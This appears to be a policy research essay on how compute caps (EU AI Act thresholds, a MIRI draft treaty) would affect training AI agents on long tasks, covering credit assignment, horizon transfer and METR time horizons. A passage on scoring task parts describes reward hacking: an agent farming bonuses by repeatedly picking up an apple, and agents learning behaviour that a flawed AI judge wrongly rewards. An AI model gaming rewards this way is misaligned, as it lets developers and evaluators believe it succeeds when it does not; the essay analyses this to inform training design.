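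Value estimates don't remove the difficulty. A short continuation from the first afternoon would show the booking system working well. To learn that using local time was a mistake, the estimator needs long rollouts that run until the fourth day. Similarly, a research direction may produce a year of sound experiments and no useful result. Reasoning Cache has a similar problem because it gives no reward to a segment that gathers information for later but gets its own answer wrong.

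If an agent makes only a few such decisions per project, a developer can reserve full-length rollouts for those and train everything else on parts of the task. No published experiment has measured how many full-length rollouts this would take for tasks lasting days.

Scoring parts of a task also gives an agent more opportunities to cheat. If the agent earned a bonus each time it picked up the apple, it could put the apple down and pick it up again. Credit based on changes in V avoids this trick because returning to the same state cancels the gain, but it doesn't help if V is wrong in a way the agent can exploit.

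Small errors in a checker also add up. In the 20-part job, suppose the check accepts one in ten bad parts. Each accepted part has a 4% chance of being bad, and the chance that all 20 are sound is 43%. Retrying increases the risk because each failed attempt is another chance for a bad part to be accepted. Developers can catch many of these errors with a final test of the whole job, which is one reason BEACON still uses the outcome reward.

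Even when every part works, the parts may not fit together. One component may record prices in cents while another reads them as dollars, and each will pass its own tests. The chained school problems showed a similar effect on a small scale, as the untrained model solved far fewer chains than its success on single problems would suggest. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) found that, in all four areas it tested, agents' performance collapsed early as tasks grew longer. It argues that long tasks require a distinct kind of generalisation, because each action changes the situation and the goals depend on one another.

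Training an agent to hand over its work is difficult for the same reason that training on long tasks is. Wu and colleagues rewarded each summary by how often the next segment succeeded. Training on summaries alone did not improve the model, and adding it to the usual training made the result worse. They think good summaries often got no reward because the problem was too hard to finish in one more segment.

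### Who scores the parts?

Tests and simulators can score some parts with very little compute. For the rest, a developer needs a judge model, and the extra compute depends on what the judge has to do. These estimates are for a single million-token rollout split into 20 parts. They assume a judge the same size as the agent and leave out the compute used for attention.

| How the parts get their scores | Extra compute | Total with training |
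|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | Close to zero | 8NT |
| Four 50,000-token continuations from each of two points | 0.8NT | 8.8NT |
| An AI judge reads the whole rollout once | 2NT | 10NT |
| Four full continuations after each of the first 19 parts | 76NT | 84NT |

An AI judge that just reads therefore adds only 25% to the compute for a rollout, and it saves compute overall if it reduces the number of rollouts by more than a fifth. The method in the last row is more accurate because it is based on what actually happens next, but it saves compute only if it cuts the number of rollouts more than tenfold.

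The bigger risk with an AI judge is that its scores are wrong, especially on open-ended work, where models' judgement is weaker. *KLong* relied on an AI judge whenever an attempt ran out of time. Chen and colleagues warn that training and evaluation are both moving towards scores for individual steps and may share the same biases. An agent could then learn behaviour that the training judge wrongly scores highly, and the evaluation judge would miss the problem because it has the same flaw.

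Human judges cost far more. If a specialist at $100 an hour spends ten minutes on each of the 20 parts, scoring one rollout costs about $330, compared with $3.40 to $6.80 for its compute, based on the earlier estimate for the million-token example. Judging every rollout by hand would cost about $1.4 billion. Judging 1,000 rollouts would cost about $330,000 and give the developer 20,000 scored parts for training or testing an AI judge.

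A compute cap wouldn't restrict human judging, which uses no FLOP. Aguirre's count would include an AI judge's compute, but at 2NT FLOP per rollout, the judge would use only a small part of the cap.

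## Whether skill on short tasks carries over to long ones

Scoring the parts of a task reduces the compute needed to train on long tasks, but a developer might need hardly any such training. If a model that has mastered ten-minute jobs could do ten-hour jobs with little further training, a few long rollouts would be enough, and their length would barely affect the total compute. This possibility is the strongest challenge to Premise 4, that no training method using less compute teaches the same skill. Kim and colleagues' puzzle-solving agents carried their skill over to longer tasks in this way, over a modest range of lengths.

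### Cotra's mixture of horizons

Cotra faced the same question in 2020, when she needed a single effective horizon for a model with both quick and slow skills. A StarCraft player uses reflexes continuously, tactics several times a game, and a strategy that proves itself only at the end. She had heard three views of how such skills average out:

- Predicting what comes next teaches nearly everything, and long skills need only a little extra training. The effective horizon is then short.
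- Some fixed share of the training data, perhaps 1% or 10%, must be long. If 1% of data points last a year, the average is at least 3.7 days, however short the rest are.
- Short skills transfer partly, so the number of data points needed falls steadily as they get longer.

She turned the idea of partial transfer into a small model. It has ten levels of horizon, from one subjective second to a billion (about 32 years), each ten times as long as the one before. A share q of the data goes to the shortest level, a share q of what remains goes to the next, and so on, and the last level takes whatever is left. The average horizon is:

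H = q × [1 + 10(1 − q) + 10²(1 − q)² + … + 10⁸(1 − q)⁸] + 10⁹(1 − q)⁹

With q = 0.8: H = 0.8 × 511 + 512 ≈ 921 seconds, or about 15 minutes

With q = 0.2: H ≈ 0.2 × 19.2 million + 134 million ≈ 138 million seconds, or about 4.4 years

Training compute is proportional to H in Cotra's formula, so it differs by a factor of about 150,000 between these two values of q. Even at q = 0.8, more than half of all the experience comes from data points that last 32 years, although only one data point in two million is that long.

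The threshold is q = 0.9, where each level has about a tenth as many data points as the one before. Every level then takes roughly the same amount of experience, and the average horizon is only nine seconds. The curriculum example reached the same threshold when the number of rollouts halved with each doubling in length.

The model works for rollouts too. Suppose the hypothetical developer with 10^11 active weights runs four million rollouts, divided among five lengths from 1,000 to 10 million tokens. Leaving out attention:

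| q | Rollouts of 10 million tokens | Average tokens per rollout | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 4,600 | 1.5 × 10^22 |
| 0.8 | 6,400 | 28,000 | 9 × 10^22 |
| 0.5 | 250,000 | 703,000 | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 million | 4.2 million | 1.3 × 10^25 |

Nobody has measured q for a language-model agent. Cotra gave some reasons to think it might be high. For example, a large model trained on sums of increasing size would probably learn to handle sums of any size, because learning the rules of arithmetic is the most natural way to do well on all of them. OpenAI's Dota 2 bot trained with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20. But its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy, so the bot won without fully learning to plan over a whole game.

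She also considered using the size of the human genome as a limit on how much there is to learn over long horizons. The genome holds only about 750 megabytes, so evolution can't have stored much more than that about living for years. If this limit applied to training, a model that learned new video games as fast as a person should have cost only two or three million dollars to train. Nobody had built one, which she took as evidence against the idea.

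Cotra at first favoured the view that some fixed share of training must be on long tasks, but became very uncertain. She thought different intuitions about this explained much of the disagreement over when transformative AI would arrive.

### From four steps to sixteen

One of the cleanest tests of transfer suggests that skill on short tasks carries over poorly to long ones. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, a model that solved every four-step workflow solved a quarter of the eight-step ones and none of the 16-step ones. The tasks involve sorting and filtering tables. At each step the model sees the tables produced so far and two possible operations, picks one, and writes the command for it. On steps 5 to 16 of the longest workflows, it picked correctly 50.4% of the time, about the same as guessing, even when every earlier step was right.

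The reason seems to be clutter in the prompt. Every step adds another table, so a model trained on four-step workflows has had no training on prompts with ten tables. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* tested the same model a second time, hiding the contents of every table except those the next step needed. The model then solved all 20 eight-step workflows and 18 of the 20 sixteen-step ones.

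So four-step training had taught the model to choose an operation, but not to ignore irrelevant tables. This supports the case for transfer less than it first appears. Choosing which tables to hide requires knowing the next step, so hiding them gave the model part of the answer. An agent several hours into a real project has to work out for itself which information is relevant.

The failure was easy to repair, though. The researchers trained another copy on 50 complete 16-step workflows, which contain as many actions as the 200 four-step ones, and it solved 17 of 20. Results varied when they repeated the training. A much larger model, with 27 billion weights and no practice on these workflows, solved 19 of 20 at eight steps and 16 of 20 at sixteen, with every table in view. It came from a newer generation, so size may not be the only reason for its success.

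All of this training was supervised, so it avoided rare success and noisy credit assignment, which raise the number of rollouts needed in reinforcement learning. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which skills short tasks fail to teach than of how much compute it would take to teach them.

### Chains of competition problems

*R-HORIZON* (2025) tested 25 reasoning models on chained problems, as *h1* did, but with harder mathematics. A model has to get every answer in the chain right. The middle column below shows what compounding errors alone would produce if every problem were equally hard.

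| Model and problems | One problem | Five, from compounding alone | Five, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 51% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 67% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 72% | 69.2% |

On the 2024 problems, the Qwen model did almost as well as its accuracy on single problems would suggest. It did far worse on the 2025 problems, although they were only slightly harder for it one at a time. A single number for how well skill carries over would not show that difference.

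Most of the extra mistakes were in solving the problems. The models seldom failed to carry a number from one problem to the next. They tended to spend too long on the early problems, rarely went back to check them, and often stopped before answering the last ones. These are failures to manage a long piece of work, and a single problem gives a model no practice at that. (The models date from 2025, and newer ones may manage better.)

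The researchers then trained a model with 7 billion weights by reinforcement learning, rewarding only the final answer in each chain. The table gives percentage accuracy. MATH500 is easier than AIME.

| Training | AIME 2024, single | AIME 2024, pairs | MATH500, single | MATH500, chains of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 16.4 | 93.6 | 11.8 |
| Single problems | 57.9 | 16.7 | 95.6 | 8.4 |
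| Pairs | 65.4 | 34.1 | 95.4 | 21.4 |
| Chains of four | 62.9 | 34.8 | 94.6 | 50.6 |

Training on single problems raised accuracy on single problems but not on pairs, which agrees with *h1*. But training on chains of four raised accuracy on chains of eight from 12% to 51%, and training on pairs also helped with chains of eight, though less. Chains of four may have transferred better than single problems because they already require a model to pace itself. If the same holds for real tasks, a developer needs to train a model on some tasks with several stages, but not necessarily on tasks of the full length.

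### The record of frontier agents

Laboratory tasks like these are much smaller than the ones the best agents now do. METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than double the estimate of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, according to Planned Obsolescence. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

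In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its researchers took up that problem in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

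Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months, which is eightfold growth a year. The rise from o3 to Opus 4.6 was closer to twelvefold a year. Roughly tenfold a year is a fair summary, given the wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6.

Outsiders can't tell whether this is horizon generalization, because developers don't publish the lengths of the tasks they train on. A job that takes a person 12 hours might take an agent one or two, so a developer could have run many full-length rollouts of such jobs in training. Success on much longer projects suggests generalization more strongly. Planned Obsolescence mentions agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. I doubt that any developer had trained agents on many projects of that size from start to finish. However, these two projects were unusually well specified, and such projects are fairly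 easy to split into parts.

METR's results for GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, provide some evidence about why agents fail. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The pattern of GPT-5's results suggests that it could do some kinds of work and not others, and that length was not the main obstacle in this range. If small random slips had caused the failures and affected every task equally, GPT-5 would have passed each task about half the time, and all six of METR's usual attempts at a task would have had the same result only 3% of the time. If a missing kind of work can be practised separately, a developer may be able to teach it with short exercises.

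### Has compute grown as fast as horizons?

If training an agent took a fixed number of full-length rollouts, the compute for reinforcement learning would grow in proportion to the agent's horizon. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares METR's time horizons with estimates of the total compute that OpenAI used for training and experiments between 2018 and 2025. The horizons doubled every seven months over that period, and compute grew at nearly the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year.

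That looks like proportionality, but compute wasn't the only input that grew. Whitfill and colleagues' model amounts to:

time horizon ∝ (A × C)^γ

C is training compute, and A, a multiplier for algorithmic progress, grew an estimated 3.5-fold a year. A × C grew almost twelvefold a year while horizons grew 3.3-fold, which makes γ, the exponent relating horizon to A × C, about 0.5. With methods held fixed, ten times as much compute would lengthen the horizon only about threefold, and a tenfold longer horizon would take roughly a hundred times as much compute.

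This is even worse than proportional, but it doesn't measure how much compute long rollouts need, because most of the compute in that period went to other things. To check the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared differently sized members of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which came out before developers scaled up reinforcement learning for agents. Larger models had longer horizons, and the relationship was a fairly straight line on logarithmic axes over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

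If more pretraining lengthens the tasks a model can complete, some long-horizon skill must come from training with a horizon of one token. The evidence covers only two model families. The researchers inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks, and the trend levelled off slightly at the top.

Since 2024, horizons have grown much faster than 3.3-fold a year. Developers could have been training on much longer rollouts even if growth in total compute did not speed up as much, because reinforcement learning initially used very little compute. By Ord's figures, its compute grew about a hundredfold relative to pretraining between o1 and Grok 4. That increase could have allowed rollouts a hundred times as long, while total training compute only doubled.

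| Rollout length, relative to the start | Reinforcement learning compute | Total, if pretraining uses 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 101 |

The record so far therefore fits both the hypothesis that training compute must grow in proportion to horizon and the hypothesis that skill on short tasks carries over to long ones with almost no extra compute. Their predictions differ only in the last two rows of the table, where reinforcement learning takes up most of the total compute. Even there, better methods could hide the difference. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency both kept growing at their earlier rates, their product would grow almost twelvefold a year, enough for rollouts to become ten times longer each year even if compute must grow in proportion to their length.

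Methods may now be improving faster than that. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times is plausible. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that compute for experiments is the only important limit on finding better methods. Under that assumption, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of horizons. The slowdown in compute growth implied by OpenAI's spending forecasts would then delay one-month horizons at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. If AI labour also speeds up research, the delay should be shorter.

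Newer agents might also do longer tasks because they use more tokens while working, even if training hasn't changed. METR checks that each agent has a large enough token budget, so part of the measured growth could come from agents making better use of a bigger budget. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed ten models through 71 research and engineering tasks lasting up to 12 hours. Average scores rose from 38.3 at an early checkpoint to 44.9 at the end of the budget. Over the same period, the share of models still improving on a given task fell from 83% to 48%.

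More time alone doesn't turn a short-horizon agent into a long-horizon one. In formal mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored similarly early on, but their scores later diverged. In software engineering, models that did well on scientific reasoning tests were more likely to keep improving late in a run, while skill at repository work better predicted the final score. Those reasoning tests consist of separate questions, so this is weak evidence, based on only five models in each category, that short-task ability matters for persistence.

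### What METR's hours measure

Comparing tenfold growth in horizons with tenfold growth in compute assumes that each tenfold increase in human time is an equal step in difficulty. METR's method has this assumption built in. For an agent that succeeds with probability p on tasks that take people t minutes, it fits:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here α is higher for more capable agents, and β sets how quickly success falls with each doubling of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) replaces the straight line with a curve that can bend, fitted to METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. In their fit, difficulty for AI barely changes between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and stays close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five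 hours.

GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so part of the growth since then was across this easy, flat region and needs less explanation, whether by compute or by transfer. The region doesn't explain the later rise from an hour and a half to 12 hours. The data are weaker for tasks that long. METR usually times about four people on a task, but Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the tasks have no valid measured time and rely on an expert's estimate, and long tasks rely on estimates more often.

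These problems affect the growth rate less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

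The estimated growth rate could also be biased. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

### Slow or unclear feedback

METR's older tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check, which makes them similar to the tasks developers train on. In its earlier work, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

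Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam puts the benchmark frontier in September at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon, which would therefore be about 12 minutes.

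The comparison has weaknesses. The benchmark estimates come from a general index of AI ability rather than METR's own tests, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. If one task in five is impossible, no agent can reach 80% on any length of task. But a thirtyfold gap is large, and in the direction one would expect from METR's own findings.

For the November update, METR tested models on work that depends on judgement. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, as Newsroom America reports.

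Scoring an argument is a short task, so models' weakness at it can't come from a lack of long rollouts. The skill is hard to train with rollouts of any length because developers have no automatic test for good philosophical judgement. Poor results on open-ended work are therefore weak evidence that long practice is necessary, although people often cite them as evidence for it. Choosing a research direction is both slow and hard to judge, since results can take months to arrive and researchers may still disagree about whether the choice was good.

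## What a compute cap would still restrain

A compute cap can't make open-ended work easier to grade, but it can limit how many long attempts a developer runs. The 8NT estimate of a rollout's compute, which leaves out attention, gives the number:

rollouts allowed = cap / 8NT

| Active weights | Tokens per rollout | Cap of 10^23 FLOP | Cap of 10^24 FLOP | Cap of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
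| 10^11 | 1 million | 125,000 | 1.25 million | 12.5 million |
| 10^11 | 10 million | 12,500 | 125,000 | 1.25 million |
| 10^10 | 1 million | 1.25 million | 12.5 million | 125 million |
| 10^10 | 10 million | 125,000 | 1.25 million | 12.5 million |

These are upper limits for a developer who spends the whole cap on rollouts. Attention would roughly halve the figures for the larger model, even if the agent started a fresh context every 125,000 tokens.

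Nobody knows how many long rollouts are enough, but published runs on shorter tasks give a rough range. Morris and colleagues improved a model's school mathematics with about 90,000 rollouts, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 5.3 million. K2-Horizon's developers use 1,024 to 2,048 rollouts per update, so 100 to 200 updates would take about 100,000 to 400,000. By that standard, a cap of 10^23 FLOP leaves the larger model enough rollouts for a modest run at one million tokens each, but far too few at ten million.

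However, not every rollout has to be full length. In the curriculum example, which ended at one million tokens, only the version that cut the number of rollouts to a quarter with each doubling in length fits under 10^23 FLOP. The effect of such a cap therefore depends on how quickly the number of rollouts can fall as they get longer, which no one has measured for real agents.

If the cap also covers pretraining, model size matters more than rollout length. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP. At 6N FLOP per token, training a model with 10^11 weights on 1.7 trillion tokens of text uses all of it and leaves nothing for rollouts. Training a model with 10^10 weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which leaves enough for five million rollouts of a million tokens each. A tight cap on total compute would therefore push developers towards small models before it stopped them from training on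 long tasks.

### What the rules count

The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold but does not cap training compute. Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict access to models and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

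Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a compute cap as part of a proposed treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

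*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four give thresholds, and only the MIRI draft gives one for post-training. Of the other three, one would ban training above 10^25 FLOP and two, including Aguirre's, above 10^27. With 10^27 FLOP, the larger model could run a million rollouts of 1.25 billion tokens each. An agent writing 100 tokens a second would need nearly five months to finish one rollout of that length, so clock time would restrict training long before the cap did.

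Even the meaning of "training compute" is unsettled. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes a disagreement over whether thresholds should cover only pretraining or also post-training and running finished models. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what to count in the EU.

| | EU rules | MIRI draft |
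|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated in rollouts | Almost certainly count | Probably count, but there is no explicit rule |
| Successive rounds by one developer | Add up | No explicit rule |
| Further training of an existing model | Brings duties above a third of the original compute, if another company does it | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |

Neither the guidelines' counting rules nor the draft's definitions mention rollouts by name. But *Recital 111* of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, and under the guidelines this includes generating non-public data that the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. Rollouts are also text that a model generates for its own training, so the same rule should apply to them, even when the algorithm drops a group because every attempt failed.

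The MIRI draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's weights, including reinforcement learning and curriculum training. Generating rollouts is part of that process, but a developer might argue that only the updates count toward the cap. Excluding generation would make little difference in ordinary reinforcement learning, where generation takes 2NT of the 8NT total. But if a developer makes 100 attempts at each task and trains only on the best one, generation takes 200NT and training 6NT, so excluding generation would allow about 34 times as much training.

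Splitting up the training could be another loophole. The draft's limits apply to a "run", and its definitions don't settle whether two runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on the same model count as one. Inspectors could refuse to approve the second, but they would have no say over runs below 10^22 FLOP. Each of those could include 12,500 rollouts of a million tokens each for the larger model, and ten in a row would add up to the post-training limit.

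Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. They calculate that 16 chips at 50% of peak speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, so ten such runs would take about ten weeks. At 10% of peak speed, which is within Denain and Wu's range for reinforcement learning, the same ten runs would take a year.

The boundary between pretraining and post-training is also debatable. Under the draft, reinforcement learning counts as pretraining if it comes before any adaptation to particular tasks, so the developer of a new model might claim the higher limit of 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning on a broad range of long tasks.

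The draft is clearer about existing models, and counts any further training of them as post-training, whatever the method. Scher and colleagues say that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many have public weights. They don't think anyone can stop people from using those models, but they think inspectors can prevent large modifications.

The EU takes a looser approach to existing models. A company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes responsible for the new version only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Composer 2.5 would be far over that threshold, since Cursor's figures imply that its further training took five to six times as much compute as training the base model.

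If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, and the model is already in the EU's "systemic risk" category, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The middle case of the worked example, with 4.1 million rollouts of a million tokens, would fall just below it. The guidelines don't specify whether the compute from several smaller modifications is counted together.

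The EU can also regulate autonomy without relying on FLOP. The Commission can classify a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, and Recital 111 lists the model's level of autonomy and access to tools among the possible reasons. This could cover a small model that is unusually good at long-horizon tasks.

### Where a cap would bite

Rollout length matters most under a limit like the MIRI draft's 10^23 FLOP for post-training. For the larger model, going from 100,000 to ten million tokens per rollout cuts the number of rollouts possible under that limit from 1.25 million to 12,500. In groups of 16, with one group per task, that covers about 780 tasks. If 2% of attempts succeed, the model gets about 250 successes, which is very few for learning a broad skill.

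Developers also need compute for experiments, many of which fail. If a cap of 10^24 FLOP covered those too, it would leave less for the final run. If that run took a tenth of the total, as Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI in 2024, it would get 10^23 FLOP, enough for 125,000 rollouts of a million tokens each instead of 1.25 million.

The EU guidelines exclude exploratory research and failed experiments in generating data from the compute they count, and the MIRI draft limits each run separately. The compute used by failed experiments is therefore a stronger argument for limiting how many chips a developer has than for capping the FLOP behind each model.

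The MIRI draft would also require experiments above 10^22 FLOP to get approval and use only training methods on an official list. If regulators wanted to prevent reinforcement learning on very long tasks, they could leave it off the list, which would be more direct than relying on the compute cap.

### Staying under the limit

A developer can get ten times as many rollouts from the same compute cap by using a model with a tenth of the active weights. But a smaller model is usually less reliable, and small differences compound over a long task. If the larger model gets each step right 99% of the time and the smaller one 98%, the larger model completes about 13% of 200-step tasks and the smaller one about 1.8%. Ten times as many attempts would then give the smaller model only about 1.3 times as many successes.

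Mixture-of-experts models can complete more rollouts with the same compute because they use only some of their weights for each token. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion, so 10^23 FLOP would be enough for about 390,000 rollouts of a million tokens each, three times as many as for the example model. A cap on FLOP therefore favours this design, which need not make the agent less capable.

Imitation can save far more compute. If recordings of successful long attempts already exist, the model can train on them in a single pass. This takes 6NT FLOP per recording, uses no compute on failed attempts, and gets a training signal from every token the agent wrote. For the larger model, training on 10,000 recordings of a million tokens each would take 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval. *KLong*'s model got most of its improvement this way, from thousands of rollouts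 by Claude.

However, the recordings have to come from people or an agent that can already do the work. Imitation is much better at spreading long-horizon skill than at creating it. If every developer were under the same cap, the recordings would come mostly from older models, and copying those models offers no obvious way to surpass them.

How much compute counts for imitation depends heavily on the rule. Aguirre would include the compute used to train the teacher model. The EU guidelines exclude both that and the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. A developer could therefore download published recordings and count only the 6NT it uses to train on each one.

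Companies can also restrict access to their models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, and that the model was late partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, which is training on another model's answers. If the sources are right, distillation is valuable enough that losing access to it can delay a major release, and it is easier to restrict than critics of compute caps might assume. Restricting access doesn't prevent developers from training on recordings that are already public.

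A cap is less effective against a developer who starts from a strong existing model, because they can skip pretraining and may need only a little more training, as Morris and colleagues' experiment with 13 trained parameters suggests. This is why a separate limit on post-training matters.

It is unclear whether a limit of 10^23 FLOP is low enough. RollArt's production run used an estimated 10^23 to 4 × 10^23 FLOP and would probably exceed the limit. The larger *CompactionRL* run used at most about a hundredth of the limit. But both runs had rollouts much shorter than a million tokens, so they don't establish what a developer could teach a strong model about week-long projects within the limit.

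A developer can also spend more compute when the agent is in use. Wu and colleagues' model worked on mathematics problems for 512,000 tokens after training on segments of 16,000. The MIRI draft doesn't limit this, and Scher and colleagues say controls on the use of models would have to be more invasive.

Aguirre's proposal does limit processing speed, to 10^20 FLOP per second. That would hardly affect one agent, since the larger model needs only 2 × 10^13 FLOP per second to write 100 tokens per second. The limit would allow five million copies to run at once. The better reply is that extra compute helps only an agent that can use it well, and in *Long-Horizon Scaling* fewer than half of the models' attempts were still improving at the end of the budget.

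### Blocking and delaying

Algorithmic progress makes a fixed cap looser each year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of a threefold improvement a year. Suppose long rollouts make a skill cost ten times as much compute as a cap allows. The wait until the skill fits under the cap is:

years = log(10) / log(3) ≈ 2.1

| Compute needed, relative to the cap | Methods improve 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
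|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 100 times | 11.4 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 times | 17 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |

A cap blocks a skill only if developers can never train it within the limit. If training methods keep improving, a fixed cap delays the skill. The 1.5-fold column might apply if the cap also slowed research, since developers need compute to test new methods. Improvements can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

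Regulators can respond by lowering the cap. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms and hardware. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, and the change could last up to thirty days without approval from the United States and China.

But enforcement gets harder as the limit falls. To keep up with threefold improvements, the largest cluster allowed without monitoring would have to shrink from 16 H100s to fewer than two within two years. Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of under 100 chips to be difficult to find. They warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued, so they also propose banning research into better training methods. They want a halt that could last for decades, which a cap alone would be unlikely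 to provide.

A shorter delay might still satisfy someone who wants time to test agents or pass laws, and it could grow if developers elsewhere keep advancing. If training compute must rise in proportion to rollout length, and the number of rollouts stays the same, a developer under a fixed cap could lengthen its rollouts threefold a year, or ninefold in two years. If developers elsewhere continued the recent trend of roughly tenfold a year in time horizons, and rollout lengths kept pace, their rollouts would grow about a hundredfold in those two years. The capped developer might hardly fall behind, though, if skill on short tasks carries over well to longer ones.

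### The chip rule of November 2026

A recent American rule gives an early look at how developers react to losing compute, although it limits access to chips and not the FLOP used for each model. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. It also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing export controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

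Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2.5, normally releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the interval to grow to at least a year if it loses all its overseas computing. This is some evidence that compute is a bottleneck for a leading developer, and that the developer expects such a loss to delay its releases rather than stop them. If every release takes the same amount of compute, doubling the interval implies a loss of about half the supply.

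Z.ai's recent releases also show how a developer can adapt. GLM-5.5, its delayed flagship, has roughly three trillion weights, and one source said the chip rule could push its release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion weights.

Moonshot's longer interval is only a forecast. The anonymous sources spoke within about a week of the rule taking effect and described what would happen if the company lost all overseas access. Even if the delay comes, its cause will be hard to identify. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that the American government and American AI companies are clamping down at the same time, so Chinese developers may lose chips and training data together.

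The case also isn't evidence about rollout length. Moonshot needs chips for pretraining, experiments and serving customers as well as for reinforcement learning, so a shortage would delay its releases even if every rollout were short. Better evidence would be a developer that lost much of its compute and whose agents then kept improving on short tasks but stopped improving on long ones.
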